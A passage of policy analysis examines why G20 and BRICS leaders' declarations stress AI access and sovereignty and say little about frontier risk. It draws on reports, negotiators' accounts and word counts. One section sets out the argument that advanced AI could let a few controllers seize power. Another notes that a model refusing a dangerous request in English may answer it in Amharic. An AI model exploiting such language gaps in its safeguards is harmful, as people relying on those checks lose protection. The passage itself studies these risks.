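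Brazil's science minister, Luciana Santos, told BRICS Brasil that all new technologies can widen the gaps between countries because they transform how economies produce things. Luiza Lobato, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, similarly thinks the Rio statement addresses the whole technology market and not only AI, according to the BRICS Policy Center's *BRICS Summit Declaration Includes AI as a Global Priority*. The centre notes that Trump had recently threatened tariffs on countries that tried to regulate American technology companies. A government facing such a threat has good reason to see technological dependence as a present danger.

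Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, compared the BRICS statement with one from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 countries that works on internet freedom. They read the two texts side by side, without coding or counting anything. The coalition's text starts from human rights and recommends risk assessments and due diligence. The BRICS leaders put development and inequality first, and Rodrigues and colleagues see the leaders' concern about AGI as part of a challenge to the power of large technology companies.

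Agonnoude and colleagues tracked how often and in what context BRICS leaders used "sovereignty", "inclusiveness" and "fairness" in their declarations from 2020 to 2025, and found that sovereignty changed from a mainly political idea into one about technology. This fits the classification of the Rio statement's paragraphs, more than half of which are mainly about access, sovereignty and development. But none of the three terms is about danger, so the analysis can't show whether attention to risk rose or fell over the same years.

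#### Is concentrated power a frontier risk?

Some scholars go further than Lula and treat concentrated control of AI as a safety problem in its own right. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI systems could do that work, whoever controlled them would need the consent of far fewer people. Iluobe and Selvan include this danger among their structural risks. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who argue that sufficiently advanced AI could allow unprecedented seizures of power, and Khanal and colleagues, who find that a few institutions dominate frontier development and increasingly have state-like influence.

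The argument has considerable merit. The danger depends on the most capable systems, could be severe, and might be impossible to reverse. It could also arise without any failure of control, since the AI would do exactly what its owners wanted. A government that worried only about rogue systems could make the danger worse by giving a few trusted companies a monopoly in the name of safety.

Accepting the argument would change the assessment of the texts only slightly. The BRICS leaders' paragraph on AGI would count as closer to naming a severe harm, but it names inequality and technological dependence, which are milder than a seizure of power. The assessment of the G20 leaders' declarations would barely change, because their AI sections deal with unequal access and not with control by a few.

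This explanation fits Brazil well but fits China poorly, because China has leading AI developers of its own and asked for tests based on levels of risk in its 2023 initiative. Importing countries also face the other dangers. A Brazilian hospital, for example, can depend on a foreign model and also be the victim of criminals who use one.

The explanation would be much weaker if governments that import AI rejected safety wording even when it came with better access. The September call came close to such an offer by pairing stronger oversight with help for every region. South Africa and the UAE signed at the launch, but Brazil and India did not, so the evidence is mixed.

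### Do access and safety compete?

Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial". If so, developing countries need not choose between wider access to AI and safety, which makes silence about frontier risk harder to understand. Iluobe and Selvan cite Ireri and colleagues (2026), who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, state capacity and languages differ. For instance, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Amharic, and a tester who speaks only English would miss this.

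Much of what local testers need, including good data in local languages, would also help a country build its own useful AI. A university could adapt a model for farmers, then check whether the same model helps people write malicious software. Anit Mukherjee's *Bridging the AI Divide*, a chapter in a Brazilian policy paper on BRICS, proposes combining the two aims in an "AI Safety and Opportunities Collaborative", a permanent scientific panel based in the Global South.

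Existing programmes could supply some of the people needed to test frontier models. *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI for Africa Initiative is to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff in the use and challenges of AI, and to support 1,500 researchers through an incubator. Most of them will never test a frontier model and don't need to, but if even a few dozen of the researchers learned how, African governments would have more independent advice.

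Access and safety compete in some cases. Money spent on a testing laboratory can't also be used to connect schools, at least at first. The conflict is sharpest when a test finds a dangerous ability, because the safe response is to restrict the model, and people who had hoped to use it lose out. Open models have to be tested before release. These are reasons to plan access and safety together, but they don't explain why leaders would write about access alone.

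### Division of labour

The G20 and BRICS might leave frontier safety to forums better suited to it. Nobody seems to have argued publicly that the G20 does this on purpose, but some people support a narrower version of the argument about BRICS.

Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister and BRICS sherpa, is one of the few negotiators to describe the talks. He said members were aligning national positions and shared principles, not setting binding standards, and that it was too early to speak of a unified BRICS framework, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*. Agonnoude and colleagues similarly argue that BRICS is less interested in creating a regulator above its members than in preparing joint action in international forums. On this view, governments use BRICS to agree on what to say at the UN, and detailed work on any risk should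 happen elsewhere.

Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the BRICS agenda may explain why the leaders want the UN at the centre but don't specify how it should carry out its work. The same could apply to the G20, since leaders who have to cover debt, food, energy and several wars in one document will not also produce a technical standard for AI evaluations.

Other forums have specialised in frontier AI. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the Bletchley Declaration and a G7 code of conduct for developers, both from late 2023, as notable among multilateral texts for their emphasis on generative and general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference says that the United States helped set up an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models, and that the network's members cooperate on testing. In September 2026, Sam Altman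 of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

But the BRICS leaders objected in Rio to having so many separate initiatives, partly because these could erode trust in multilateralism, according to TechAfrica News' *A Seat at the Table* (2025). Given how strongly they objected, they probably hadn't chosen to spread the work among specialised forums. Some of these governments also can't easily take part in such forums. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the network of safety institutes, and Rodrigues and colleagues say that travel costs and visa rules keep people from poorer countries away from meetings where much of the bargaining happens in the corridors.

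If the division of labour is deliberate, the texts should also show some sign of it, because the G20 often gives work to other institutions. In the Johannesburg declaration, for example, the leaders asked the board of the International Monetary Fund to draw up principles by spring 2026 for reforming its voting shares and governance. They could have added a sentence asking the safety institutes to report on frontier models. The BRICS leaders came closer to such a request when they backed the UN's scientific panel, but they did not ask it to examine severe risks.

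The G20 also has market power that the specialised forums lack. Aguirre's proposal to shut unsafe companies out of national markets would cost a developer little if one small country adopted it, but no large developer could ignore the combined markets of the G20 members if they acted together. This is an argument for a larger G20 role, though it assumes an agreement that Washington currently does not want to make.

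Events in 2026 partly tested the explanation that the G20 stayed silent on frontier safety because the AI summits were covering it. If that were right, G20 members should have shown more interest once the summits turned to other matters. The AI summit in New Delhi in February concentrated on access and benefits, but the G20 ministers who met in Chapel Hill in September did not take up frontier safety, which counts against the explanation. A smaller group of governments did take it up that month, outside the G20 and BRICS.

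### Consensus

The fullest inside account of a G20 negotiation comes from the Institute for Economic Justice, a left-leaning South African think tank. Its staff attended the talks on the Johannesburg declaration at various stages as official advisers to the South African sherpa's team. Ramburuth and colleagues conclude in the institute's report that a G20 outcome is only "the lowest common denominator that all members can agree on".

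In the last round, the sherpas reportedly negotiated for 23 extra hours. One unnamed member objected so persistently to language on women that the others dropped the terms "gender" and "unpaid care", although the G20 had used them before. The negotiators also opened the text with "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg" to work around the absence of the United States.

Agreement on AI was also difficult. South Africa's AI task force ended with a chair's statement, as did the digital economy and research groups, so ministers had no joint text on AI to pass to the leaders. Ramburuth and colleagues do not say who objected or to what. But they do report that 17 members endorsed the chair's summary on energy, while the United States, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Turkey did not.

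The report also includes word counts for the three most recent leaders' declarations.

| Number of uses | New Delhi (2023) | Rio de Janeiro (2024) | Johannesburg (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary" | 30 | 8 | 27 |
| "Non-binding" | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| "Commit" or "commitment" | 29 | 60 | 55 |
| "Debt" | 8 | 10 | 28 |

Ramburuth and colleagues reasonably see a slight softening since Rio, but the leaders used "commit" nearly twice as often in Johannesburg as in New Delhi. Such counts can mislead. For example, the leaders mentioned debt almost three times as often as the year before but, according to the report, made no new commitment to relieve it. The counts of AI sentences in the G20 declarations likewise measure how much attention the leaders gave AI, not how determined they were to act on it.

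Agonnoude and colleagues have a different theory of how consensus works in BRICS. They borrow the term "overlapping consensus" from the philosopher John Rawls and use it for an agreement on general principles that each party can interpret to suit its own interests. On their account, the wording only has to be broad enough for members to mean different things by it. Vladimir Putin, for example, has said AI could help Russia's central bank set interest rates, but that a human must make the final decision and take responsibility for it. Russia could therefore accept the Rio statement's "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" with banking in mind, while another member was thinking of rogue AI agents.

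Consensus would favour vague wording on AI risk, and the positions of the largest members make precise wording even harder to agree. Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Russia considers common BRICS standards premature. China's proposals for testing were left out of the Rio statement, although *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, describes that statement as close to Chinese policy. India has called for human control in a speech, but has preferred to write about access when it is the host.

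Yet there is no sign that anyone tried to get frontier risk into the Johannesburg text and failed. In their section on AI, Ramburuth and colleagues regret the loss of Rio's language on digital divides and on including workers, and they would have liked a stronger role for the UN. They do not mention loss of control or large-scale misuse, either as topics that members rejected or as ones the declaration should have covered. Their institute works on economic justice, so they might have paid little attention to such a proposal. Diplomats may also not propose what they expect another member to block, and a veto of that kind would leave no record.

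Chair's statements help distinguish a lack of agreement from a lack of interest, because a host can issue one without everyone's approval. If consensus were the only obstacle, frontier risk should appear in them. It appeared in one when France chaired the G7 digital ministers in October 2026. But when India issued a chair's statement for the BRICS foreign ministers in May, the reported passages on AI were about growth, cooperation and access. That was before the July breaches, and India may have kept to wording that the other ministers had already approved. Even so, India could have raised frontier risk if it badly wanted to, and it does not seem to have done so.
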